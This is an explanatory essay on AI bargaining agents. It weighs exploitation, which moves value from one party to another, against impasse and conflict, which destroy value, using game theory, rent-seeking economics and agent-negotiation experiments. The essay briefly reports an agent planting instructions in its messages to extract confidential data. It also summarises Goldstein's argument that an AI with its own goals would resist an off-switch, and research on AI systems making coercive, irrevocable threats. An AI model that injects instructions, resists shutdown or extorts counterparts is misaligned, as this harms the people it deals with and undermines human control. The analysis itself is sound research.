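# Exploitation and conflict as failures of AI agents: value moved against value destroyed

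## Two ways an AI agent can fail in a bargain

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone and chooses its own steps. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on markets with AI agents, lists search, negotiation, communication and direct buying and selling among the jobs these agents can take over. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the other side of the bargain, whether a human or another AI agent, is the counterpart.

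An agent that bargains can fail its principal in two ways. It can give away too much, so that the counterpart gets most of the deal's value. It can also fail to close a deal that would have benefited both sides, and perhaps get into a conflict that leaves both worse off. The first failure, exploitation, mostly moves value from one party to another, while the second destroys it. This suggests that exploitation is the less serious failure, since someone still gets the value. Whether that ranking holds depends on whether exploitation itself destroys any value, whose gains count and by how much, and how many more exploiters appear once agents are known for giving in.

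Meta, OpenAI and others are already rolling out agents that take a shopper's instructions and do the buying, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist recounts how Meta's Muse agent found a cheaper plan with the columnist's own internet provider, then offered to call the provider's hotline and ask for the retention team. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that agents may also come to negotiate customer-service disputes and salary offers. It describes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asking law firms how a lawyer presses a client's case while honouring a fair outcome. Anthropic is weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without turning paranoid, according to Realtid's *AI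 ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish business news story. The right level of suspicion has to avoid both failures, because a trusting agent gives money away and a paranoid one loses deals.

### One sale, five endings

A seller will not sell her machine for less than 40, which is her cost, and a buyer will pay up to 140, which is what the machine is worth to him. Each uses an AI agent to negotiate. If the machine sells at a price p, the buyer gains 140 − p and the seller gains p − 40, so their gains add up to 100 at any price. That 100 is the surplus, the value an agreement creates over what the parties have without it. At the disagreement point, where the agents reach no agreement, the seller keeps her machine, the buyer keeps his money, and each gains 0.

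| How the bargain ends | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 90 (fair) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sale at 135 (exploitative, though both gain) | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Sale at 150 (harmful to the buyer) | −10 | 110 | 100 |
| Impasse, no sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight, each side spends 20, no sale | −20 | −20 | −40 |

In every row with a sale the total is the same. Raising the price from 90 to 135 takes 45 from the buyer and hands the same 45 to the seller. Economists call a change of that kind a transfer: one party is worse off and another better off by the same amount. An impasse, the failure to reach an agreement that would have benefited both, is another matter. The 100 that a sale would have created does not exist, and neither party has it. The term for value that someone loses and no one gains is deadweight loss. The fight adds 40 of spending to that, so it leaves the two of them 140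 short of any sale. (All these totals treat a unit of money as equally valuable in either pocket, an assumption that needs a defence of its own.)

Exploitation means taking far more than a fair share from an agent by using its errors or its readiness to concede. At a price of 135, the buyer is still 5 better off than with no deal, so he has no reason to wish his agent had walked away, at least if he never bargains again. Exploitation is harmful when it leaves the victim below the disagreement point, as a price of 150 does by leaving the buyer 10 worse off than with no deal.

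An agent might agree to 150 because it has to work from its own picture of what the principal wants, and that picture can be wrong, or the counterpart can tamper with it. A counterpart that doesn't tamper with it can still try to extract information. A seller's agent that learns the figure 140 can ask for 135 with some confidence. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and NDTV Profit mentions one in which an agent tried to get confidential information out of the other by planting instructions in its own messages.

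The fair share is harder to determine than it looks in the table. A price of 90 splits the surplus evenly, which is a sensible convention when nothing else distinguishes the parties. But many people would call 110 fair if the seller is poor and the buyer is a large company, and some would call any price fair if both sides freely accept it. So the line between a good bargain and exploitation is blurry, though the disagreement point marks fairly sharply whether exploitation leaves the victim with some gain or with a loss.

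In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with different mixes of models, and only one run was binding. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model did the selling and for $38 when the weaker one did. Only the price changed, so the $27 difference is a transfer between the two people. We can't tell whether $38 was exploitative without knowing what the bike was worth to each of them. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point), so a principal on the losing end of such a gap may never find out.

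Impasse often starts from the same private information that exploiters look for. Suppose the seller's agent wrongly guesses that the machine is worth 170 to the buyer and holds out for 160. The buyer's agent can't correct the guess by announcing the true figure, because that would invite a demand for 135. Nor can it claim a limit of 100 and expect the seller's agent to believe it. The two may stop talking with 100 on the table. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists bargaining among the risks that arise when parties know different things. The survey uses "conflict" for any case in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which includes a plain impasse. For counting losses, it is more useful to define conflict narrowly, as parties spending or destroying resources to hurt, coerce or resist each other. This definition excludes a plain impasse,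 which leaves both parties where they started.

### Hard bargaining and extortion

A seller's agent that says "135 or no sale" is bargaining hard. It may be bluffing or greedy, but the machine is real and the buyer wants it. If he refuses, he ends up at 0, the same as before the seller came along.

Now suppose the same seller has no machine to offer. Her agent demands 20 from the buyer and threatens to flood his business with false complaints if he does not pay. The complaints would cost him 30 and would cost her 5 to produce. If he pays, he loses 20 and she gains 20, for a total of 0. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses 30 and she loses 5, for a total of −35. The best available total is 0, which is what they had before she contacted him, so there is no surplus to divide, as there is in hard bargaining. This is extortion, which means demanding payment for not carrying out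 a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict.

The threat also makes it less clear which outcome to use as the disagreement point. Paying 20 leaves the buyer 10 better off than facing the false complaints, so an agent that simply compares its options once the threat is made will pay. But the buyer is still 20 worse off than if the seller had left him alone. To judge whether extortion has harmed the victim, the disagreement point has to be the position without the threat. Otherwise any extorter could make harm count as a benefit by threatening something worse.

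A threat is extortion only if the party making it has no other reason to inflict the harm. A landlord whose agent threatens to sue over unpaid rent is not an extorter, because the landlord would have reason to sue even if nobody ever paid to prevent it. Settling out of court saves both sides their legal costs, so this bargain does create a surplus. A company that files a hopeless suit only because the defendant will pay to be rid of it is an extorter. Many actual disputes contain some of both, and an agent that sees only the messages may have trouble telling whether a claimant has a case.

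Both hard bargaining and extortion can end in a fight. Refusing a hard bargain risks losing value the parties could have created together, while refusing an extorter risks only the threatened harm and whatever each side spends on the fight. The argument that a bad deal is better than no deal therefore fits hard bargaining more naturally than extortion.

### Why an agent cannot simply avoid both

An agent's counterparts adapt to its behavior, and their designers have interests of their own, so skill alone probably won't let it accept every good deal, refuse every bad one and never fight. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course material *Mixed Motive Settings* considers the suggestion that developers could just make agents friendly and altruistic, and responds that there are clear financial incentives to make them strategic and robust against exploitation as well. Toughness can also lead to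 rejection. In the bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), one group of software agents took the most surplus with aggressive proposals, but the other players frequently rejected them.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest early treatment of the tension. Its motivating case is two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them without having agreed on any rules. The paper's simplest game is a version of a textbook problem about two people choosing a concert. The same two players meet over many rounds, and in each round each picks B (Bach) or S (Stravinsky). If both pick B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2. If their picks differ, both get 0.

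Both players prefer any match to a mismatch, but the first would rather match on B and the second on S, and each can defend that choice on principle. B gives the highest total payoff, 5 against 4, while S gives the worse-off player as much as possible. Tossing a shared coin between the two can also be defended, because it maximises the product of the players' expected payoffs. Each of these principles is a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by everyone's payoffs. An agent that maximises the total plays B, and one that maximises the worse-off player's payoff plays S. When the two meet, they earn nothing in any round, although each follows a rule that treats both players impartially.

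This can happen even if nobody writes a fairness rule into the agents. Stastny and colleagues also used LOLA, a learning method in which an agent takes account of how its counterpart is learning. Agents trained in separate runs settled on different conventions and then failed to coordinate with each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs coordinated well.

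For agents with an explicit rule, the team adapted approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm published by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich in 2017. Each agent learns a cooperative way of playing and a punitive one. It cooperates until it detects that its counterpart has departed from cooperative play, then punishes for a while before cooperating again. Cooperating means maximising the single welfare function that the designers chose, and punishing, in this version, means minimising the counterpart's reward.

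The weakness appeared in a second game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid that holds two coins at a time. Both must step on the first coin together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the second. Always taking the joint coin gives the highest total payoff, but a rule that also takes equality into account lets the worse-off agent sometimes collect the second coin. An agent following the highest-total rule sometimes treated this as cheating and punished it, so a disagreement about fairness led to conflict.

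The remedy was to give an agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with any function in its set. When the counterpart's play does not match, the agent first checks whether the counterpart is following a different welfare function, and if so, it picks again from its own set. It punishes only what it classifies as defection. In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, pairs of agents then failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

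The coin game gave similar but less clear results. On a scale where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best that one of the two rules allows, an agent that always sought the highest total and a counterpart that always sought to reduce inequality scored 0.12. When the first agent could use both rules, the score was 0.91, and when only the second could, it was 0.69. Oddly, when the two agents swapped fixed rules, the score was 0.92. Presumably each agent then had the rule that favoured its counterpart, and neither asked for more than the other was ready to give. Different ideas of fairness seem to do the most damage when each party holds the one that favours it.

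When a flexible agent meets a rigid one, it keeps drawing rules until one matches, and the only rule that can match is the counterpart's. A flexible first player who meets a counterpart that plays only S will end up with 2 a round, when 4 was possible. Flexibility is still the right choice against that counterpart, because sticking to B would have brought 0. It hurts the first player earlier, when the other company decides what to build, because a company that expects to meet flexible agents does best to deploy a rigid one. Exploitability is how much a counterpart can gain at an agent's expense by choosing its strategy against that agent. The exploitation here is mild, since the rigid counterpart gets no more than an equal split, but a counterpart that insists on a price of 135 would exploit a yielding agent in the same way.

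A better algorithm would not solve the problem. This follows from the definition of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose that "both play B" and "both play S" are both equilibria, and that the first player insists on B while the second insists on S. The second player is then doing what it would do in the S equilibrium, so the first player's best reply is to go along with S and collect 2. Insisting on B cannot bring it more than that. By the same reasoning, the second player cannot get more than the 1 it would have had by conceding. Two insisters can therefore expect at most 2 and 1 per round, a total of 3, when either equilibrium would have given them a total of 4 or 5. They would reach 3 if, for example, a third of the rounds ended with both on B, a third with both on S and a third in a mismatch.

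If the first player's designers made their agent give way more readily to cut that waste, everything saved would go to the second player, because the first player cannot get above 2 against this counterpart. The second player would then earn more than 1 by insisting, compared with 1 by going along with B. "Both play B" would no longer be an equilibrium, and the second player would have a reason to insist every time. A strategy that counterparts cannot exploit in this way must therefore waste some surplus whenever one of them insists. The waste can also be much larger than the minimum. Stastny and colleagues prove that a class of repeated games has equilibrium strategies that harshly punish any departure from their own norm, and that lead both sides to punish each other forever when their norms differ.

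This work is early evidence about AI. Stastny and colleagues presented it at two workshops of the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The agents were small reinforcement-learning systems, some little more than tables of probabilities, and they had no language to negotiate in. Each knew its counterpart's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators almost never do, and people had written the list of fairness rules and the procedure for switching between them by hand. We can infer almost nothing from the coin-game scores about how often today's language-model agents would deadlock or give in. The theoretical bound is more reliable because it rests on the definition of equilibrium, and it would apply to agents of any size whose norms clash in this way. It doesn't establish how much surplus must be wasted in a given market, or how often agents will meet a counterpart that insists on its own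 norm.

In the machine sale, a buyer's agent that always accepts 135 in the end will never lose the surplus of 100, but it gives every seller who hears about it a reason to ask for 135. An agent that refuses anything above 90 will pay 90 to sellers who know its policy and can adjust to it, but it will fail to buy the machine from a seller's agent built to hold out for 135. To choose one of these policies or something in between, the designer of the buyer's agent needs to know how bad it is to hand over 45 compared with destroying 100.

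## The argument that being exploited is the lesser loss

The case for treating exploitation as the lesser failure has four premises.

1. Exploitation leaves the total value unchanged, because one party gains what the other loses.
2. Impasse and conflict lower the total.
3. A unit of value counts the same whoever holds it.
4. We can judge each case alone, without asking how its outcome changes later bargains.

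On this argument, an agent does less damage when a counterpart exploits it than when it ends up in an impasse or a fight.

The machine sale fits the first two premises because the total is 100 if the sale goes through at any price, 0 if there is an impasse and −40 if there is a fight. Premise 3 lets us treat the larger sum of money as the better outcome. Premise 4 excludes effects outside this sale, so they cannot reverse the ranking. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 2 has the best support, while the doubts about the costs of taking, whose gains count and encouraging exploiters bear on premises 1, 3 and 4 respectively.

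Parts of the ranking hold without premise 3. At a price of 135, both parties do better than in an impasse, so there is no need to weigh one party's money against the other's. Even at 150, the buyer loses only half of what he would lose in the fight. Premise 3 is needed when exploitation is harmful and the alternative is a plain impasse. A buyer who pays 150 is 10 worse off than with no sale, and the sale is the better outcome only because the seller gains 110.

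The argument also compares totals, while a principal mostly cares about their own share. Suppose the seller's agent asks for 135 and the buyer's agent can either accept or insist on 90. If it insists, the seller is equally likely to give in or to make no sale. Accepting brings the buyer 5 and keeps the total at 100. Insisting brings him 25 on average and cuts the average total to 50. An agent that works only for the buyer should insist as long as the seller gives in more than one time in ten. An agent that wants to waste as little value as possible should accept if there is any risk of an impasse. The conclusion is therefore poor advice for a buyer choosing an agent. It is better suited to someone responsible for both sides, such as a regulator, the operator of a marketplace, or a developer whose agents bargain for both parties, as Claude did in Anthropic's Project Deal.

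### Value never created and value destroyed

Premise 2 covers two different kinds of loss. In an impasse, the parties lose at most the surplus they would have created, and often less. If the seller finds another buyer who values the machine at 130, the failed first sale wastes 10 instead of 100. The two parties may also be able to talk again next week.

The losses from conflict have no such limit. Each side in the machine dispute spent 20, but they could have spent 200 each on a machine that offered them a joint gain of 100. Some of that money would be transferred to lawyers, but the lawyers would have used up working hours that could have produced something else. Conflict can also destroy things that the two sides were never bargaining over, such as a reputation or a city.

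An obvious objection is that conflict should not count as a loss if one side rationally chose it. People fight because they can gain from it, and the winner of a lawsuit or a war may come out well ahead.

### Why rational parties fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two parties dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them in expectation, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The winner of a fight would come out with $80, but before it starts the two expect only $60 between them, because fighting will cost them the other $40.

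More generally, let p be the first party's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two parties' costs of fighting, measured as shares of the stake. Fighting is worth p − c₁ to the first party and 1 − p − c₂ to the second. The first will therefore accept any share above p − c₁, and the second will concede any share below p + c₂. The range between these limits has width c₁ + c₂, the total cost of fighting. As long as that cost is above zero, there are settlements that both parties prefer to fighting. Fearon assumes that both sides dislike gambling or are indifferent to it, that they can divide the stake finely, and that neither enjoys fighting for its own sake.

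This result helps the four-premise argument more than it may seem to. A party that concedes until it keeps only $30 does as well as it could expect to do by fighting, while its counterpart gets $70 instead of $30. Compared with conflict, even the most lopsided settlement in the range costs the weaker bargainer nothing. (Compared with being left alone it may cost a great deal, which is why extortion needs separate treatment.)

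Since a better settlement always exists under these assumptions, something must stop the parties from reaching it. Fearon considers three explanations. The first is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose everyone knows that fighting costs the first party $20, but only the second party knows whether fighting costs it $20 or $5. The second party accepts anything from $30 up if its cost is high, but holds out for $45 if its cost is low. The first party can ask for $55 and always get it, or ask for $70 and risk a fight that is worth $30 to it. If the chance of the high cost is three in four, asking for $70 brings an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = $60, so the first party asks for $70. A quarter of the time, the two fight and lose $25 between them. Compared with asking for $55, asking for $70 gains the first party an average of $5 and costs the second $11.25,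 with the remaining $6.25 destroyed by fighting.

Asking the second party how much it would lose by fighting doesn't help. If the first party asked for less whenever it heard "I would lose little by fighting", the second would say so every time, and the statement would carry no information. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate. A few days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies. Sharing that knowledge might have produced a compromise, but it would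 also have weakened Japan's military position. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more believable than words, but Fearon points out that they can themselves raise the risk of war.

The second explanation is that a party may be unable to commit to a deal. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may fight now, because the rival can't commit to keeping today's terms once it is able to demand better ones. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this model to future AI systems and expects rapid gains in AI capability to create the same problem between humans and AIs. He argues that a dispute over an off-switch would be especially hard to settle, because an AI system with its own goals would weaken its position in every later bargain by agreeing to have one. His argument is theoretical and concerns AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that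 conflict with ours. Shopping agents face a milder version of the problem, since courts and payment services can hold their principals to most deals.

The third explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided, and Fearon finds it the least convincing. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, but states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions elsewhere. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell has suggested a neater lottery. Two countries that agree on each side's chance of winning a war could let a trusted simulator decide who wins, and both would avoid the losses of a real war. But the loser of the draw may then prefer to fight, which fits the conclusion of Powell (2006) that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

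Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Similarly, if developers train an AI agent to win good prices but do not penalise it for lost deals or legal bills, it may take risks that its principal would not have accepted.

### Trades that strategic offers block

Private information can waste value even when the parties cannot fight. The standard example comes from *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983). A seller's cost s and a buyer's value b are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own number. Both submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise they do not trade.

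With honest offers, they would trade whenever b exceeds s. The gain b − s would average 1/6 per meeting, counting meetings where no trade is worthwhile. But honesty is not the best strategy. If the seller raises her ask a little, she gets half of the increase in every trade that still goes through and loses her whole margin on the trades that now fail.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the field, describes the equilibrium that wastes the least. In it, the buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/12, so bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. For the seller, the two effects of raising the ask a balance when (3/4 − a)/2 = a − s, which gives a = 2s/3 + 1/4. By the same reasoning, the buyer's bid is his best reply to that ask. They trade only if the bid is at least the ask, which simplifies to b − s ≥ 1/4.

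On a scale from 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 51.7. A buyer who values the good at 70 bids 55, and they trade at about 53.3. A buyer who values it at 60 bids about 48.3, which is below the ask, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 20.

All trades worth less than 1/4 fail in this way. A gain of size g has density 1 − g, so the average gain that survives is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, about 16% less than 1/6. About 44% (7/16) of the meetings in which a trade would help both parties end without one, but the share of value lost is much smaller because these are the least valuable trades.

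Now suppose the buyer's agent is easy to exploit because it always bids its true value and the seller's agent knows this. The seller's best ask becomes (1 + 2s)/3. The table gives the average gains per meeting on the scale from 0 to 100.

| Offers | Buyer | Seller | Total | Possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 0% |
| Honest buyer, strategic seller | 3.7 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 11% |
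| Both strategic | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 16% |

The honest agent gets its principal only about half of what a strategic one would have got. But the two sides' total gain is slightly higher than when both are strategic, as we would expect from the four-premise argument. The strategic seller still wastes 11% of the possible gains, even though the buyer doesn't resist. She asks for more than her cost to get a larger share, and so loses sales to some buyers who could have paid her cost.

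So attempts to gain a larger share also cause impasse. A seller who demands 135 exploits a buyer who values the machine at 140 but fails to sell to one who values it at 120. If we consider only the demands that succeed, exploitation looks like a pure transfer, and we count the sales that the same demands prevented as someone else's failure.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that replacing sealed offers with a better procedure cannot recover all the lost trades. Their theorem applies to a risk-neutral buyer and seller whose private values are independent of each other, when gains from trade are possible but not certain. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade while keeping participation voluntary, giving both parties a reason to be honest and needing no outside subsidy. This holds however many rounds of offers the procedure allows and however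 clever the bargainers are.

In the uniform case, removing every reason to shade an offer requires giving each party the full gain from each trade, so the buyer pays only s and the seller receives b. Each gains b − s, but the trade creates that amount only once, so an outsider has to supply the rest, at an average cost of 1/6 per meeting. The outsider cannot recover this through entry fees, because a seller whose cost is 1 and a buyer whose value is 0 expect to gain nothing from the market and would refuse to pay, and the outsider cannot tell who they are. Ausubel and colleagues show that every fully efficient and honest procedure gives the parties the same expected gains as some version of this one, so the deficit is unavoidable for all such procedures. They also show that no unsubsidised procedure can do better than the sealed-offer equilibrium in the uniform case, so the 16% loss there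 is due to private information.

The theorem has limits that matter for AI agents. If both sides know that a deal is worthwhile, a fixed price can work. For example, if everyone had known that the seller's cost was below 50 and the buyer's value was above 100, a posted price of 75 would have sold the machine every time. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two values are correlated. Competition reduces the inefficiency, which falls roughly as 1/m² in a market with m buyers and m sellers. The loss should therefore be most serious when two agents have nobody else to deal with.

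### Failed trades in real markets

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) examined how much actual bargainers lose, using about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers, banks and rental companies. If the bidding ends below the seller's secret minimum, the buyer and seller bargain. Larsen estimated what the cars were worth to buyers from the auction prices, and bounded what they were worth to sellers from the prices sellers accepted or turned down.

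About 35% of the negotiations failed. Some of those failures were harmless, because the seller valued the car more than the buyer did. But in 17–24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more and the two still didn't trade. These failures wasted 12–23% of the available gains.

That range includes the 16% from the uniform example, but the cause is mostly different. Larsen estimates that private information alone would cost only about $9–59 per negotiation under the best possible procedure. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by $223–1,123, depending on the type of seller and on where the true values lie within his bounds. The parties may have settled into a wasteful pattern of play, alternating offers may be a wasteful way to bargain, or the ideal procedure may be too complicated for anyone to run. In the first two cases, better agents or better rules could recover much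 of the loss.

Consumers seem to do worse than car dealers. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, analysed 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay. When the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, at least 37% of negotiations for the median product ended in impasse. The comparable figure for used cars is roughly 21–27%. Both studies infer people's private values from their offers, so the results depend on assumptions about how people bargain. Both also study humans, and the impasses they measure involve no fighting.

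### Conflict between powerful AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has made the most sustained case for worrying about costly conflict between AI systems. Clifton (2020) sets out its research agenda in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, where "transformative" means changing society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agenda is meant to prevent "cooperation failures", which are potentially catastrophic inefficiencies such as destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods.

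Clifton argues that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. AI systems may also be able to commit themselves in ways that people can't, which could start a race to make irrevocable threats or demands before the other side does. Two systems that committed to incompatible demands at the same moment would be unable to reach a deal. Greater transparency might help the systems notice such commitments in time, but it would also make committing more attractive, since a commitment only works if the other side can see it. Clifton leaves open which effect would be stronger.

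A companion piece, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, explains why even very intelligent systems that are skilled at bargaining might fail to reach a settlement. They may start from different beliefs about each other, so that one makes a threat it considers credible and the other takes it for a bluff. They may also have committed themselves to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit them. In the article's example, two AI systems dividing territory go to war because one makes a final offer it considers fair and the other, to protect itself from exploitation, has committed to refusing anything below its own standard.

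This case for concern relies mainly on the size of the stakes. It shares premise 2, since the group describes conflict as inefficient throughout, but it barely needs premise 3. The article's human analogy is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could have led to a nuclear war so bad that both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender. If both sides would rather surrender than fight, we can tell that the war is worse without adding up gains and losses across them. The group also treats exploitation as more than a transfer. Clifton lists coercion among the failures to prevent, and he counts extortion as harmful to its target even before anyone carries out the threat.

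All of this is theory, and the claim that losses will grow with capability is a plausible conjecture that no estimate supports. If it is right, it is a strong reason to consider war between powerful AI systems worse than almost any unfair deal. It doesn't apply to two agents that fail to agree on a used car or a broadband contract, where the most they can lose is the value of the deal. In bargains of that size, the case for preferring exploitation has to rest on the four premises.

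## When taking value also destroys it

The totals for the machine sale leave out what the two sides spent before they discussed the price. The seller may have paid for software that estimates the highest price a buyer will accept, and the buyer may have paid for software that hides it. If they spent that money only because exploitation was possible, exploitation has lowered the total, and the first of the four premises is false.

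Economists long left out the same kind of spending when they measured the harm from monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers pay more and others stop buying. Economists counted the extra payments as a transfer and only the lost purchases as a loss. On that basis, Arnold Harberger put the American loss from monopoly in the 1950s at about 0.1% of national product, according to Econlib's short biography *Gordon Tullock*.

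The economist Tullock objected to this method in 1967, in an article now available as Tullock (2008), *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. He cited Robert Mundell's warning that people would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important" unless someone re-examined the tools behind such studies. The estimates Tullock later listed for monopolies and tariffs in Europe and the Americas were all 1% of national product or less.

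### The thief's crowbar and the owner's lock

Tullock's argument is easiest to see with theft. By the old method, a theft of $100 costs society nothing, because the thief gains what the owner loses. That method leaves out the money the thief spent on a crowbar, the evenings he spent watching houses, and the money the owner spent on a lock. None of this adds to the $100, and both people would have used the time and money for something else if the $100 could not be stolen. The owner pays for the lock even if nobody ever tries to break in.

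Rent seeking is economists' term for spending resources to capture value instead of creating it. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) states the general principle that people turn a transfer into a social cost when they use up real resources to get it. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) applied the idea to bargaining and war as well as theft, and included what people spend to stop a transfer away from themselves.

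The waste can be as large as the loot. Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, write the cost of a theft as C − C + L, where C is what the victim loses and the thief gains, and L is what the thief gave up in order to steal. The two Cs cancel and leave L. If anyone can become a thief, people will switch to theft from jobs such as plumbing until it pays no better than plumbing does, and at that point L equals C. Tullock argued in 1989 that the true cost was twice as high, because society also loses the plumbing that the thief never did. Cowen and Tabarrok reply that customers would have had to pay him the full value of that plumbing, so one thief's change of career leaves them no better off. (If thousands of thieves became plumbers, plumbing would get cheaper, and customers would then gain something extra.)

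Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, used the same reasoning to measure the social cost of monopoly. Firms will spend money on lobbying, lawyers or extra service to win a monopoly. Under his assumptions they spend as much as the monopoly is worth, so the whole transfer from customers becomes a social cost. If a monopolist raises its price by 10% and demand has an elasticity of 1 (a 1% price rise cuts sales by about 1%), the traditional deadweight loss is about 5% of the transfer. Counting the transfer as waste makes the loss about 21 times as large. Posner's approach raises Harberger's estimate from 0.1% to 3.4%.

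Posner distrusted that last figure because Harberger had looked for monopolies by their high profits, and a firm that has spent its expected monopoly profits on getting the monopoly will not look unusually profitable. American airlines in the early 1970s, for example, earned only a normal return even though regulation kept fares about 66% above the competitive level, by the average of the estimates Posner collected. The airlines spent the extra revenue on better service to compete for passengers.

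### How much rivals spend on a prize

A simple model gives the waste for any number of rivals. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth R. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets a refund, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. This is a Tullock contest, named after a model he published in 1980. A rival that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain

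R · x/(x + Y) − x.

Spending one more unit raises the first term by R · Y/(x + Y)² and costs 1. The two are equal at the best x, so R · Y = (x + Y)². If all the rivals are alike, they all spend the same x, so Y = (n − 1)x and R(n − 1)x = n²x². Each rival therefore spends R(n − 1)/n², and together they spend R(n − 1)/n.

In the Tullock contest, two rivals for a prize of 100 spend 25 each and waste 50 in total. Ten rivals spend 9 each and waste 90 in total, leaving each with an expected profit of 1. In Posner's example, ten firms with equal chances at a $1 million monopoly spend $100,000 each and waste the full million. In the Tullock contest, each would spend only $90,000, because each firm takes into account that its own spending makes the contest more expensive to win.

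The model also covers an owner and a thief who compete for the same $100, where the owner spends on guards and the thief spends on tools. It applies to the two agents in the machine sale as well, if each principal pays for better tactics to get more of the surplus. With equal agents, each principal spends 25 to win a share worth 50, so half the surplus is lost even though the deal closes and neither side exploits the other.

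Cheaper agents would not reduce this waste. In the model, each rival weighs the cost of an extra unit of effort against how much it improves its chances. If computing becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, every rival buys ten times as much, and total spending stays at R(n − 1)/n.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. The rivals are equally able, value the prize equally, choose at the same time and don't mind risk, and their spending is useless to everyone else. Changing these often lowers the waste:

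- If the prize is worth 100 to one rival and 25 to the other, they spend 16 and 4, a total of 20 instead of 50. The rival who values it less still wins one time in five, which costs another 15 on average.
- If luck matters more, so that the chance of winning depends on the square root of spending, two equal rivals waste 25. (If it depends on the square of spending, they waste all 100.)
- Spending may have some use. Airline passengers did get better service, though Posner argues that it was worth less to them than it cost.
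- If lobbyists with the right connections are scarce, part of their fee is a payment for scarcity, and that part is another transfer.

Rules about who can win also affect how much people spend on competing. Posner points out that labour unions limited membership to people with attributes that money could not buy, such as being white or being a member's son. This was an ugly way to save resources, but it discouraged outsiders from spending to get in. He also suggests auctioning television licences, because an auction replaces the applicants' spending on hearings with a payment to the public. A bribe is also a transfer, but he expects people to spend real resources on becoming the official who receives the bribes. Price competition avoids the waste altogether. Ten sellers who want a careless buyer's business may undercut one another, and then the buyer keeps the money.

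Firms often appear to spend far less on lobbying than the favours they win are worth, which economists call the Tullock paradox. This is only weak evidence that real contests waste less than the model predicts because, as Posner observes, the losers bear most of the cost, and failed lobbying campaigns are easy to overlook. Cowen and Tabarrok add that relaxing the standard assumptions can raise the waste as well as lower it. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing why waste grows with the number of rivals than for predicting how much a particular market will lose.

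### Four leaks

Exploitation can reduce total value in four ways: effort goes into taking, resources go into defence, goods end up with someone who values them less, and people give up honest trade because they no longer trust each other. The examples with AI agents below are hypothetical unless they describe an experiment.

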